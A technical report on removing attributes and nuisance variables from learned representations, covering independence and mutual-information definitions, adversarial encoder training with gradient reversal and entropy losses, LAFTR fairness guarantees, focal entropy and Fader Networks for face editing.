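# Removing attribute and nuisance variables from learned representations

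## What it means to remove a variable from a representation

Machine-learning systems usually use a neural network to turn an image, a text or a recording into a list of numbers, called a representation, and other models then work from that list. Removing a variable from a representation means building the list so that nobody can work out one chosen property of the input from it, such as the gender of a text's author or the scanner that produced a medical image, while keeping most of the other content. The idea has roots in the early 1990s. Researchers call it fair representation learning, invariant representation learning or, when they start from an already trained language model, concept erasure.

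Let X be a photograph of a woman wearing glasses. An *encoder*, usually a neural network, computes a vector Z from X, called the *representation* or *code*. FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, produces 128 numbers per face, and ArcFace, another, produces 512. A *decoder* rebuilds a picture from Z, and the *reconstruction loss* measures how far that picture is from the original. Photo editing needs a decoder, but face recognition does not. The *attribute* S is the variable to remove. Here S = 1 if the person wears glasses and 0 otherwise. A *downstream task* is any prediction of a label Y from Z, such as whether the woman is smiling. Whoever trains the encoder may not know what that task will be. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) started from a situation in which third parties use the code for their own objectives.

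Face recognition codes can retain information that does not help identify a person, such as whether someone who only sometimes wears glasses has them on. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to predict 113 attributes from FaceNet and ArcFace codes. On celebrity photographs, it detected glasses with a balanced accuracy of 97.3% from FaceNet codes and 90.6% from ArcFace codes. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faces with and without glasses, so random guessing scores 50%.) Hairstyles, beards and accessories, which a recognition network ought to disregard, were easier to predict than the shape of the nose or mouth.

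### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Deleting the gender column from a table of loan applicants is an example of what the fairness literature calls "fairness through unawareness". *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) repeats the long-standing verdict that this is generally not sufficient. If S depends statistically on any of the remaining columns, those columns still carry information about it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel et al., 2024) gives the standard example of a US ZIP code, which predicts ethnicity.

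One could delete the ZIP code too, but many weak clues are harder to deal with. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to pinterest.com correlated only slightly with being female, but a browsing history contains many such visits. Suppose two groups are the same size and n features are independent of one another within each group. Each feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, but its group means differ by δ standard deviations. The best possible guess of the group from all n features is then right with probability Φ(δ√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 0.2, one feature gives 54%, a hundred give 84% and four hundred give 98%. A model that used the gender column can therefore learn essentially the same function from the other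 columns when it is retrained without that column.

*iFair* (2018) masked the protected attribute in five datasets and found that a logistic regression could still predict membership of the protected group fairly well from the masked data.

A photograph has no column to delete, so the nearest equivalent is to train the encoder without labels for S. This fails for the same reason. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) predicted gender from ArcFace codes with 96.0% balanced accuracy and a four-group ethnicity label with 90.0%, although the network had not been trained to predict either. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) cites earlier work showing that speaker verification codes also retain gender and age. Inspecting the inputs would not reveal every such attribute. Codes of chest X-rays carry patients' self-reported race, which clinicians cannot read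 from the image, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) points out.

Removal therefore takes deliberate work, which usually requires labels for S, the variable the representation is supposed to hide. A developer who never collected those labels has little to train against and no direct way to check whether S was removed.

### Independence, mutual information and leakage

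The strict definition of success is statistical independence. Z is independent of S if the codes of faces with glasses and the codes of faces without them follow the same distribution:

P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) for every set A of possible codes.

A code with this property is an *invariant representation*. Equivalently, seeing the code never changes the odds that the face wears glasses.

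*Mutual information* puts a number on departures from independence. Write H(S) for the entropy of S, the uncertainty about it measured in bits, and H(S|Z) for the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Then

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z),

which is zero exactly when Z and S are independent. If half of all faces wear glasses, H(S) is one bit. A code that settles the question has I(Z;S) = 1. A code that always leaves odds of nine to one, in one direction or the other, has I(Z;S) of about 0.53.

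Edwards and Storkey (2015) observe in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that an encoder can achieve perfect independence by returning the same vector for every input. Every method therefore also requires the representation to stay useful. Cerrato and colleagues write the problem as minimising I(Z;S) subject to I(Z;Y) ≥ α, where α is the least information about the task that the user will accept. When the task is unknown, a requirement for low reconstruction loss can replace that constraint.

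Mutual information is difficult to estimate for a vector of several hundred numbers, so researchers usually fix the encoder, train a new classifier to predict S from Z, and measure how well it does. This report calls that classifier an *attacker*, and *leakage* is its success beyond the best guess possible without Z. For example, if one face in ten wears glasses, always answering "no glasses" is right 90% of the time, so an attacker with 92% accuracy has gained only two percentage points. For a binary attribute, the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of ½ + ½d, where d is the largest difference, over all sets of codes, between the two groups' probabilities of having a code in the set. Leakage to this ideal attacker is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, but a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on that leakage.

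### Three demands that sound alike

"The code does not contain S" can mean that the code has the same distribution in both groups, that two versions of one object receive the same code, or that a particular classifier fails to predict S. Papers switch between these meanings, even though they are very different.

A code Z can be independent of an attribute S even when changing S would change every individual's code. Suppose half of all people wear glasses (S), half smile, and the two are unrelated. Let Z = 1 when a face has exactly one of the two features, and Z = 0 otherwise. Among people with glasses, Z = 1 for those who do not smile, which is half of them. Among people without glasses, Z = 1 for those who smile, which is also half. Z is therefore independent of S, and an attacker who has only Z cannot guess S better than chance. Yet putting glasses on any face flips its code. For privacy,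 a bigger problem is that anyone who has the code and also learns whether the person is smiling can deduce with certainty whether that person wears glasses.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formalized the demand for the "same output for two versions" of an input. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been had the attribute taken the value s, with all else fixed. A function f is *counterfactually invariant* to S if f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, except with probability zero. This can't be checked directly on ordinary photographs or reviews, because nobody observes both versions of one. Veitch and colleagues derived independence conditions that invariant predictors must satisfy and that can be tested on ordinary data. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee invariance, because they constrain distributions, while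 invariance constrains the output for each object. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) showed that no set of independence conditions implies invariance for individual objects.

The implication also fails in the other direction. An encoder could give the woman the same code with and without her glasses and still record her wrinkles. Because older people wear glasses more often, the wrinkles would let an attacker predict glasses better than chance.

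Requiring only that a particular classifier fail is by far the weakest of these demands, and such a failure is the easiest to report. According to Terhörst and colleagues, a classifier may fail because the pattern is absent, because the pattern is too complex for that classifier, or because the training data are too few or too unrepresentative. The risk of mistaking failure for removal is greatest when the failing classifier is the one the encoder trained against. In one experiment by Öztürk and colleagues, that classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, while a separately trained attacker reached at least 62.2% on codes from the same models.

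### Editing, hiding and ignoring

*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) lists fair and robust classification, domain adaptation, privacy and style transfer as uses for an invariant code. These uses reflect three aims, each with a different test of success.

Suppose a photo editor wants to remove a woman's glasses from a picture. The decoder receives Z and a new value of S and draws the face from them. The edit succeeds if the glasses are gone and the woman and the background are unchanged. Making Z independent of S helps, because a decoder that cannot get the attribute from Z must take it from the supplied value. Independence is not strictly necessary, though, since a trace of glasses in Z does no harm if the decoder does not use it. Edwards and Storkey applied the idea to pictures of faces with surnames written on them. They trained on separate collections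 of images with and without text, and needed matched pairs only to choose settings and evaluate the result. The surnames were the private information and had to disappear from the output picture, even if the network's inner layers retained them.

Hiding an attribute for fairness or privacy requires limiting what other people can do with the code. Usually a trusted party, perhaps a regulator, sees S and produces the code Z, and a vendor receives only Z and builds whatever classifier it likes. If Z is independent of S, so is every prediction computed from Z alone, even if the vendor acts in bad faith. Cerrato and colleagues distinguish this goal from *fair allocation*, where only the final decisions have to treat the groups alike. They argue that simpler and better understood methods often work better for fair allocation, which leaves the invariant code itself as the main reason to learn fair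 representations.

Decisions can be unfair even when the representation is fully independent of group membership. Independence gives *statistical parity*, the same rate of positive decisions in each group, but an employer can satisfy this while deliberately interviewing unqualified members of one group. Removal can also do harm in medicine, where *Classification* mentions medication that legitimately depends on race when race correlates with underlying causal factors.

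When the aim is privacy, an attribute cannot always be removed completely. Öztürk and colleagues show that if a code identifies a person, it cannot be independent of an attribute that is fixed for each person. A code could in principle carry identity without revealing whether someone is wearing glasses, because the same person can appear with and without them. A gender label recorded once per person does not vary, so success means low leakage at a tolerable loss of recognition accuracy. Hiding S also does not protect all private information about a patient. Askari and Golnari erased linearly predictable sex, race and age from chest X-ray codes, which narrowed the age-related gaps in underdiagnosis but did not change an attacker's ability to tell whose records had been in the training set.

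The remaining aim is to ignore a nuisance so that a model generalises. A hospital needs a diagnostic model to work on a new scanner, whether or not someone can tell which scanner produced an image. The test is therefore accuracy on Y when S takes new values or its association with Y has changed. Full independence from S may be the wrong target. Veitch and colleagues show that the right condition depends on the causal structure. When the label causes the input, as a reviewer's opinion of a film causes the review, an invariant predictor is independent of S among cases with the same Y. When the input causes the label and a hidden common cause links Y with S, an invariant predictor is independent of S outright. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary or fail to produce invariance.

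### From predictability minimisation to concept erasure

Training a code against a predictor goes back to *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992). The aim was to reduce redundancy within the code, with no outside attribute involved. Each unit had its own predictor, a small network that received all the other units and was trained to minimise its squared prediction error, while the units were trained to maximise the same error. One gradient calculation could serve both, since it was "just a matter of flipping signs". Ideally, no unit ends up predictable from the rest. Schmidhuber also saw why the predictors had to be nonlinear. If one unit is an exclusive-or of two others, like the glasses-and-smile bit above, a linear predictor cannot detect the dependence, so the code gets no training signal to remove it.

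Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, removed an external attribute. Their encoder assigns each person to one of K *prototypes*, points in the input space, with a probability that falls with distance. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the two groups' average assignment probabilities, summed over the prototypes; the squared error in reconstructing X; and the error in predicting Y. On census data with gender as S and income as Y, the probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between men and women. When they used the same representation to predict age, accuracy fell by less than 7% compared with a linear predictor on the raw data, while the difference between the genders in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

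Those figures need a qualification because the parity term equalises only averages. If a single prototype is drawn at random, equal averages make it independent of S. But Zemel and colleagues used the whole vector of K probabilities for the later task, and two groups can have the same average vector while differing in spread. They checked for remaining information about S with a linear predictor, which would miss such a difference.

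In 2015 researchers began using neural networks for both halves of the problem. Ganin and colleagues trained an encoder against a classifier that predicted the domain of each input, and Edwards and Storkey adapted the approach to fairness and image anonymisation. The Variational Fair Autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, from the same year, used a probabilistic autoencoder with a statistical penalty instead of an adversary. Fader Networks (2017), by Lample and colleagues, gave the decoder the attribute separately and used the adversarial method to edit faces. From 2020, work on language models shifted to concept erasure, which leaves the trained network unchanged and projects out of its representations the directions that a linear classifier uses to predict S. Face recognition also needs methods that leave the network unchanged, because retraining a deployed network changes every stored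 code and forces every person to enrol again. TEMPER, by Öztürk and colleagues, therefore learns a transformation of the codes that a trained ArcFace network produces.

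## Training an encoder against a classifier that predicts the attribute

The adversarial method trains an encoder together with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute S from the code Z as accurately as possible. The encoder learns to produce codes that make those predictions worse. A constant code would contain no information about S but would also be useless, so a third network is needed to keep the code useful, usually a predictor of the task label Y or a decoder that reconstructs X. After training, the developer keeps the encoder and discards the adversary.

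### One training step

Take a batch of face photographs with labels for glasses (S) and smiling (Y). The encoder computes a code for each face. From that code the adversary computes q, the probability that the person wears glasses, and the predictor computes the probability that the person is smiling. Each has a *cross-entropy* loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, averaged over the batch. Call the adversary's loss L(S) and the predictor's loss L(Y). Let a, t and e be the weights of the adversary, the task predictor and the encoder, and let μ be the step size. One training step then consists of three updates:

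a ← a − μ · ∂L(S)/∂a

t ← t − μ · ∂L(Y)/∂t

e ← e − μ · [∂L(Y)/∂e − λ · ∂L(S)/∂e]

The adversary and the predictor each reduce their own loss. The encoder reduces the predictor's loss but increases the adversary's, and λ sets the weight on the adversary's loss.

In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) obtained all three updates from standard training software by adding a single *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer sends Z to the adversary unchanged. On the backward pass, when the software computes how each weight affects the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. Written as a function R, the layer satisfies R(Z) = Z and dR/dZ = −λI, where I is the identity matrix. No ordinary function satisfies both equations, but software can apply the first on the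 forward pass and the second on the backward pass.

Suppose the code is a single number Z, and a face with glasses has Z = 1. The adversary computes the probability of glasses as q = σ(2Z), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)) turns any score into a probability. Here q is 0.88, so the adversary's loss on this face is 0.13. The derivative of that loss with respect to Z is 2(q − 1) = −0.24, so a larger Z would reduce the loss. Ordinary training would therefore raise Z and make the glasses easier to detect. The reversal layer multiplies the derivative by −λ, so the encoder receives +0.24λ and training lowers Z.

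In Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments, S recorded which of two image collections a picture came from, and only one collection had labels for Y. The method allows this because L(Y) can be averaged over the labelled half of the batch and L(S) over the whole batch. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), a longer account, places λ differently. The layer multiplies by −1 and λ sits in the loss, so λ also scales the adversary's update. Setting λ to zero therefore also stops the adversary from learning.

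Some researchers update the networks in turn instead of all at once. Edwards and Storkey updated the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next.

### The min-max objective and its ideal equilibrium

The three updates search for a solution to

min over e and t, max over a, of L(Y) − λL(S).

The adversary is on the maximising side because reducing L(S) increases −λL(S). Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, worked out what an ideal solution looks like. Hold the encoder fixed for a moment. The best possible adversary outputs the true probability of each value of S given the code, and its loss is then the remaining uncertainty H(S|Z). The best predictor's loss is H(Y|Z) for the same reason. This leaves a problem for the encoder alone, which is to minimise

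H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z).

The encoder cannot change H(Y) or H(S), so this is the same as maximising I(Z;Y) − λI(Z;S).

If S and Y are unrelated, as the lighting of a photograph and the identity of the person usually are, the encoder can achieve both aims at once. Xie and colleagues call this a win-win equilibrium, and every positive λ leads to it. The adversary then predicts the same probability for every face, the overall share of people who wear glasses. If S and Y are related, the two aims conflict and λ sets the trade-off between them. In the extreme case where Y is identical to S, the expression becomes (1 − λ)H(S|Z), so the encoder keeps everything about S when λ is below 1 and discards everything about S when λ is above 1.

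This analysis describes the equilibrium, assuming networks of unlimited capacity and enough training to reach it. In practice, gradient updates may never reach it.

### Three losses for the encoder

The adversary's training is much the same in every version of the method, but the encoder's loss varies. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) compared three options in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. The first, gradient reversal, trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss on the correct label. The second rewards the encoder when the adversary gives a high probability to the flipped label, such as "no glasses" for a face with glasses. This loss comes from generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fake images. The third trains the encoder to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for all values of S.

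The three encoder losses differ in how strongly they change the adversary's score for glasses. Call this score r, so that q = σ(r). For a face with glasses, the derivatives of the losses with respect to r are 1 − q, q and q − ½. When the derivative is positive, training the encoder lowers the score.

| Adversary's probability of glasses, q | Raise the adversary's loss | Reward the flipped label | Push the output to one half |
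|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

When the adversary is confident and correct, training the encoder to raise the adversary's loss gives the encoder almost no gradient. Tzeng and colleagues note that this is a problem early in training, because the adversary learns quickly. Training the encoder with flipped labels instead gives a strong gradient here, but Ganin and Lempitsky tried it and saw no significant improvement.

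The bottom row of the table shows a different problem. At q = 0.01 the adversary is already badly wrong about this face, yet raising its loss still pushes the score down at nearly full strength. An adversary that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. If it predicts "no glasses" for 99% of the faces with glasses and "glasses" for 99% of the faces without, its accuracy is 1%, but reversing its predictions gives 99% accuracy. If the two groups are the same size, the code then carries at least 0.92 of a possible one bit about glasses. The encoder should therefore bring the adversary's accuracy to chance, and an accuracy far below chance is a sign of failure.

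Such a failure can also keep training from converging. The encoder can fool the current adversary by swapping the two groups' codes, which does not hide the attribute. The adversary then learns to reverse its predictions, and the codes may swap back. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this oscillation can occur when the flipped-label loss is used and both groups' codes are changing. They used that loss but kept the encoder for one of the two image collections fixed.

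Pushing the output to one half removes the incentive to overshoot, since the gradient is zero at q = ½ and changes sign there. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) applies the idea to attributes with several values by maximising the entropy of the adversary's output. Suppose S has three values and the first is correct. The outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the same loss on the correct label, but only the uniform one gives an attacker no reason to prefer any value. The encoder's update also needs no labels for S, so the encoder can learn from photographs not labelled for glasses, although the adversary still needs labels.

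Roy and Boddeti also studied a small game in which the encoder, the adversary and the predictor had one weight each. With the predictor's weight held at zero, raising the adversary's loss made the encoder's and adversary's weights circle the equilibrium without reaching it, while maximising entropy made them converge to it. When they gave the adversary a quadratic form instead, both methods converged, so the stability of a loss also depends on the networks.

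Maximising entropy helps only because real adversaries are imperfect. If the adversary always output the true probabilities, its average loss and average entropy would both equal H(S|Z), so maximising either would give the encoder the same objective. Such an adversary could output one half for every face only if the groups were equally common. If one face in ten has glasses, its outputs must average 0.1. Entropy also gives a weak gradient when the adversary is confident. At q = 0.99, the derivative is about 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the version in the table.

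### The adversary's loss as a lower bound on information

The adversary's loss can also be used to estimate how much information about S is left in the code. Let p(s|z) be the true probability of s given the code z, and let q(s|z) be the adversary's output. The average loss splits into two parts:

L(S) = H(S|Z) + E[KL(p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is never negative. L(S) is therefore at least H(S|Z). Since I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), it follows that

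I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − L(S).

For example, let the code be a single bit that equals 1 for 60% of people with glasses and 40% of people without, and let the groups be the same size. By Bayes' rule, someone with Z = 1 wears glasses with probability 0.6, and someone with Z = 0 with probability 0.4. The best adversary outputs these probabilities and guesses correctly 60% of the time. Its cross-entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats,

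compared with ln 2 = 0.693 nats at chance. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) The difference is 0.020 nats, or about 0.03 bits. Because this adversary is the best possible, the bound is exact here. A small amount of information can therefore still matter in practice: a decision that simply copied this bit would favour 60% of one group and 40% of the other.

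An overconfident adversary could assign probability 0.9 to Z = 1 and 0.1 to Z = 0. It would still be right 60% of the time, but its cross-entropy would be 0.984 nats and the lower bound on mutual information would be negative. A negative bound gives no information, since mutual information is never below zero.

Like an attacker's accuracy, this is only a lower bound, so an adversary that fails does not prove that I(Z;S) is small. Suppose everyone without glasses has the code 0, while those with glasses are split evenly between −1 and +1. A logistic regression on Z can do no better than output one half for every code, so its loss is ln 2 and the bound is zero. Yet a classifier that squared Z first would detect glasses every time, because the code fully determines who wears them.

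The encoder is thus trained to reduce a lower bound on the quantity it is supposed to reduce. It can do this by removing information about S, or by rearranging that information so that this particular adversary predicts S worse. L(S) rises in both cases, so the training curve doesn't show which one happened.

### Fair decisions and attributes with many values

In Edwards and Storkey's fairness experiments, the encoder minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the adversary's success at predicting S and the error in predicting Y. A developer can drop the reconstruction term if nobody will reuse the representation, or the prediction term if there is no prediction task. Edwards and Storkey compared their method with the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, scoring each by its accuracy minus t times the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. They tried 100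 random settings of each method on each of five random splits of census data. The adversarial method had the higher average score for every value of t they tested between 0 and 3, and the difference was statistically significant for most of those values.

Xie and colleagues studied attributes with more than two values. The statistical penalties of the time compared two groups at once, so an attribute with n values needed on the order of n² comparisons, whereas a single adversary with n outputs can handle all the values. They also gave the encoder S as an extra input, so that it could learn, for example, to brighten a face photographed in poor light. They tested the method on photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. A logistic regression on the original images identified the person with 78% accuracy and the lighting with 96%. With the adversarially trained code, accuracy rose to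 89% for identity and fell to 57% for lighting. Removing lighting information thus helped identify people, but the removal was far from complete, since guessing uniformly among five directions is right 20% of the time. Roy and Boddeti reported 40% for lighting with their entropy loss, at the same accuracy for identity.

Madras and colleagues wanted a guarantee about the classifiers that third parties build on the code. Their method is called LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It replaces the adversary's cross-entropy with a score that averages within each group. If h is the adversary's yes-or-no guess of S, the score is

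B(h) = P(h = 1 | S = 1) + P(h = 0 | S = 0) − 1.

Suppose someone later builds a classifier that gives a positive decision to 60% of the group with S = 1 and 40% of the other group. An adversary could use these decisions as its guesses. It would be right for 60% of each group and score 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is the gap between the groups. The best adversary scores at least as high, so its score is an upper limit on the gap for any classifier that sees only Z, whatever the classifier's task or its builder's intent. A weaker adversary may give a limit that is too low. Averaging within groups matters when one group is much larger, because that group would otherwise dominate the cross-entropy.

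LAFTR can also aim for *equalized odds*, where both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, by giving the adversary Y as well. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on the insurance records of over 60,000 patients, with S indicating whether a patient was older than 70. They used a decoder and no task predictor, because without the decoder the adversary would remove everything unrelated to the original label. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the codes to predict insurance claims for ten groups of medical conditions. LAFTR gave a smaller equalized-odds gap than all four alternatives on seven of the ten tasks.

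The codes still leaked some information about age. A new classifier predicted the age group from them with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group and 78.7% for codes trained without a fairness term. Some leakage is expected because equalized odds allows the two groups' codes to differ to the extent that their labels Y differ.

The choice of fairness goal greatly affects the result. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) tested LAFTR on census data. When LAFTR was trained for equal rates of positive decisions, the gap in those rates was 0.029, but the equalized-odds gap was 0.244. When it was trained for equalized odds, the gap in positive decision rates was 0.125 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.074.

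### Instability, capacity and the weight λ

Adversarial training requires a balance between the encoder and the adversary that is hard to maintain. According to Edwards and Storkey, an adversary that is too good leaves the encoder with weak gradients, while one that is too poor gives gradients with no useful direction. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the encoder's when that accuracy fell below 60%. Xie and colleagues say that alternating updates give more control over the balance, but they chose gradient reversal, which updates both networks together, because earlier work had found this easier to optimise.

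A single outlier can also make training unstable by producing a very large gradient from the classifier, according to *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on synthetic speech. The paper cites gradient clipping, which caps the size of that gradient, as the remedy.

The adversary also needs enough capacity. Ganin and colleagues state that it should be able to compute every function that the label predictor can compute. LAFTR's argument shows why, since it depends on an adversary that can reproduce the later classifier's decisions. Under Ganin and Lempitsky's theory, the adversary should have even more capacity, enough to recognise the codes on which any two label predictors disagree. They suggested building it from two copies of the predictor, joined by a small network that learns the exclusive-or, but in their experiments they used ordinary networks with two or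 three layers and called the design "somewhat arbitrary".

Xie and colleagues ran into the capacity problem when they tried to remove the source language from the code of a model that translated French and German into English. A feedforward adversary did not work, so they used a recurrent network, which reads the code of a sentence step by step. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) also warns that a strong adversary may recover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

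There is no standard value for λ. Xie and colleagues used 1 for their fairness tasks, 2 for faces and 8 for translation. Ganin and Lempitsky increased it during training according to

λ = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The aim was to keep the encoder from following an adversary that had not yet learned anything. Fader Networks later also raised the weight gradually from zero. A larger weight does not always buy more removal. In Edwards and Storkey's census experiments, the gap between the groups shrank roughly in proportion as the adversary's relative weight rose, but beyond a certain point further increases had little effect.

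### Focal entropy, a variant from 2025

Gradient reversal is still in use, and *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) lists it among the common techniques for adapting a model to new data. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, modified the entropy loss for attributes with many values. Maples look more like oaks than buses, so making the adversary confuse maples with oaks hides more of what is specific to maples than making it confuse them with buses. For each input, their *focal entropy* divides the values of S into the k most similar and the rest, and pushes the adversary towards uniform output within each group. This gives the similar values more weight. Their encoder also produces a second code for the private information, which they discard after training.

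Klein and Nabi ran one of their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that form 20 superclasses of five, such as trees. The code had to reveal the superclass (Y) and hide the class (S). Focal entropy gave 82% accuracy on the superclass, compared with 70% for ordinary entropy, while an attacker identified the class 16% of the time in both cases. Anyone who can name the superclass with 82% accuracy can pick one of its five classes at random and be right 16.4% of the time, so with focal entropy the attacker did no better than the superclass alone would allow. For the same reason, a code that reveals the superclass cannot hold the attacker to 1%, which Klein and Nabi give as the ideal.

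Klein and Nabi's results on the photographs with five lighting directions are harder to interpret. They report 90% accuracy for identity and 20% for lighting, which is what uniform guessing would give. However, they set k to the number of lighting directions in this test, which makes focal entropy the same as ordinary entropy, so the improvement must come from something else in their system. Their comparison also lists 57% for Roy and Boddeti's method, although Roy and Boddeti reported 40%.

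Focal entropy did help on celebrity photographs, where S was the person's identity (one of 10,177) and Y was a set of visible attributes. An attacker identified the right person 6.1% of the time with ordinary entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy, while accuracy on the attributes was 90% in both cases. Against focal entropy, an attacker with about twice the capacity of the training adversary reached 0.9%, still far above the roughly 0.01% expected from random guessing.

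## Fader Networks: an autoencoder that is given the attribute separately

To remove the glasses from a photograph, a decoder must draw the face without them and keep everything else the same. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) presents a face editor whose decoder receives the attribute separately. The encoder turns a photograph X into a code Z, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from Z and the attribute S. To edit a picture, a user encodes it, changes S and decodes it again. The user can also set S to values between "no glasses" and "glasses", so the method is named after the sliders, or faders, on an audio mixing console. Training requires photographs labelled for S, but no pairs showing the same person with and without the attribute. Such pairs are hard to collect for glasses and do not exist for a change of gender.

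### Why a plain decoder ignores the attribute

An encoder and decoder trained only to reconstruct photographs cannot edit them this way. The code has to describe the whole picture, including the glasses, so S adds nothing and the decoder can reach the same loss without using it. *On Disentanglement and Mutual Information in Semi Supervised Variational Auto Encoders* (Rodriguez, 2021) describes the same weakness in a related family of models, in which the network learns to predict the label from the image and, separately, to reconstruct the image through the code alone.

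More training data would not help, because training always pairs each code with the label of the photograph it came from. During training, the decoder never receives the code of a face with glasses together with S = 0, the combination needed to remove the glasses, so the loss does not constrain its output in that case.

If S is removed from the code, however, the decoder can reduce its reconstruction error by using the S it is given separately. Suppose half of all faces wear glasses, and a pixel on the bridge of the nose has brightness 0.2 if there is a frame and 0.8 if there is only skin. If the code contains no information about glasses, a decoder that ignores S does best by outputting the average, 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on every face. A decoder that uses S can output the right value each time. Making the code independent of S also means that every kind of code occurs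 with both labels, so no combinations are missing.

Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, measured how much the adversary contributes. Their model resembles a Fader Network, but its encoder also predicts S, and a second adversary judges whether the output looks like a real photograph. They took pictures of smiling people, decoded each with the labels "smiling" and "not smiling", and used an independent classifier to check the results. Without the adversary on the code, 18.8% of the outputs labelled "not smiling" had no smile, and 81.3% of those labelled "smiling" had one. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the label made no difference to the picture. With the adversary, the success rates were 81.3% and 100%. (All these percentages are whole sixteenths, so the test set was probably small.)

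In a larger version, 98% of the outputs labelled "not smiling" had no smile, compared with 22% for cVAE-GAN, an earlier model with the same reconstruction error. cVAE-GAN was designed for *conditional synthesis*, which means generating some image of a requested kind, such as a picture of a particular celebrity. Editing means producing the same picture with one change. The code can be drawn at random in synthesis, but in editing it comes from a photograph that shows the old value of S. Creswell and colleagues conclude that a method that works for synthesis may fail at editing. For example, work on synthesis often rewards a generator when a classifier recognises the requested label in its output. When they used this reward instead of the adversary in their smaller network, it removed no smiles.

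### The two losses and the alternating updates

Let E be the encoder, D the decoder and P(s|Z) the probability that the adversary gives to the value s after seeing the code. The adversary minimises the average over the training photographs of

−log P(S | E(X)).

The encoder and decoder together minimise the average of

‖D(E(X), S) − X‖² − λ log P(1 − S | E(X)).

The squared term is the reconstruction loss, computed with the photograph's true label. The other term is the flipped-label loss described earlier, which is lower when the adversary gives a higher probability to the wrong value. If a face has glasses and the adversary gives glasses a probability of 0.9, this term is 2.3λ. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69λ. With n binary attributes, the adversary has n outputs, and the term sums their log-probabilities.

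Ideally, one would retrain the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder. That would take far too long, so Lample and colleagues alternate single steps. Let a, e and d be the weights of the adversary, encoder and decoder, and μ the step size:

a ← a − μ · ∂(adversary's loss)/∂a

(e, d) ← (e, d) − μ · ∂(encoder–decoder loss)/∂(e, d)

The second step uses the adversary's new weights.

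Lample and colleagues describe invariance in two ways: codes have the same distribution for every value of S, and two versions of the same face, with and without glasses, have the same code. They could not put the second requirement into the loss, because the training set contains no such pairs, and the adversary can enforce only equal distributions.

This difference matters for editing, as the earlier one-bit code shows. The code equals 1 when a face has exactly one of two features, glasses and a smile. It is independent of glasses, and a decoder given both the code and S can work out whether the person is smiling, so it can reconstruct both features perfectly. But if a user changes S to remove the glasses and keeps the code, the decoder also changes whether the person is smiling. Neither loss penalizes this mistake. A trained network may well learn a simpler code, but the objective does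 not require it to.

### The layers, and where the attribute enters

The encoder has seven convolutional layers. Each one slides 4-by-4 filters across its input and produces one map of numbers per filter. The filters move two positions at a time, so every layer halves the height and width. An image of 256 by 256 pixels therefore shrinks to 2 by 2, while the number of maps grows from 16 in the first layer to 512 in the last two. This reduces the 196,608 numbers in the image, counting three colours per pixel, to a code of 2,048 numbers, 96 times fewer.

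Six layers gave similar results. Eight layers leave only one number per map and performed much worse, even with more maps. According to *Overcoming the Disentanglement vs Reconstruction Trade-off via Jacobian Supervision*, a larger code improves reconstruction but gives the decoder more freedom to ignore the attributes.

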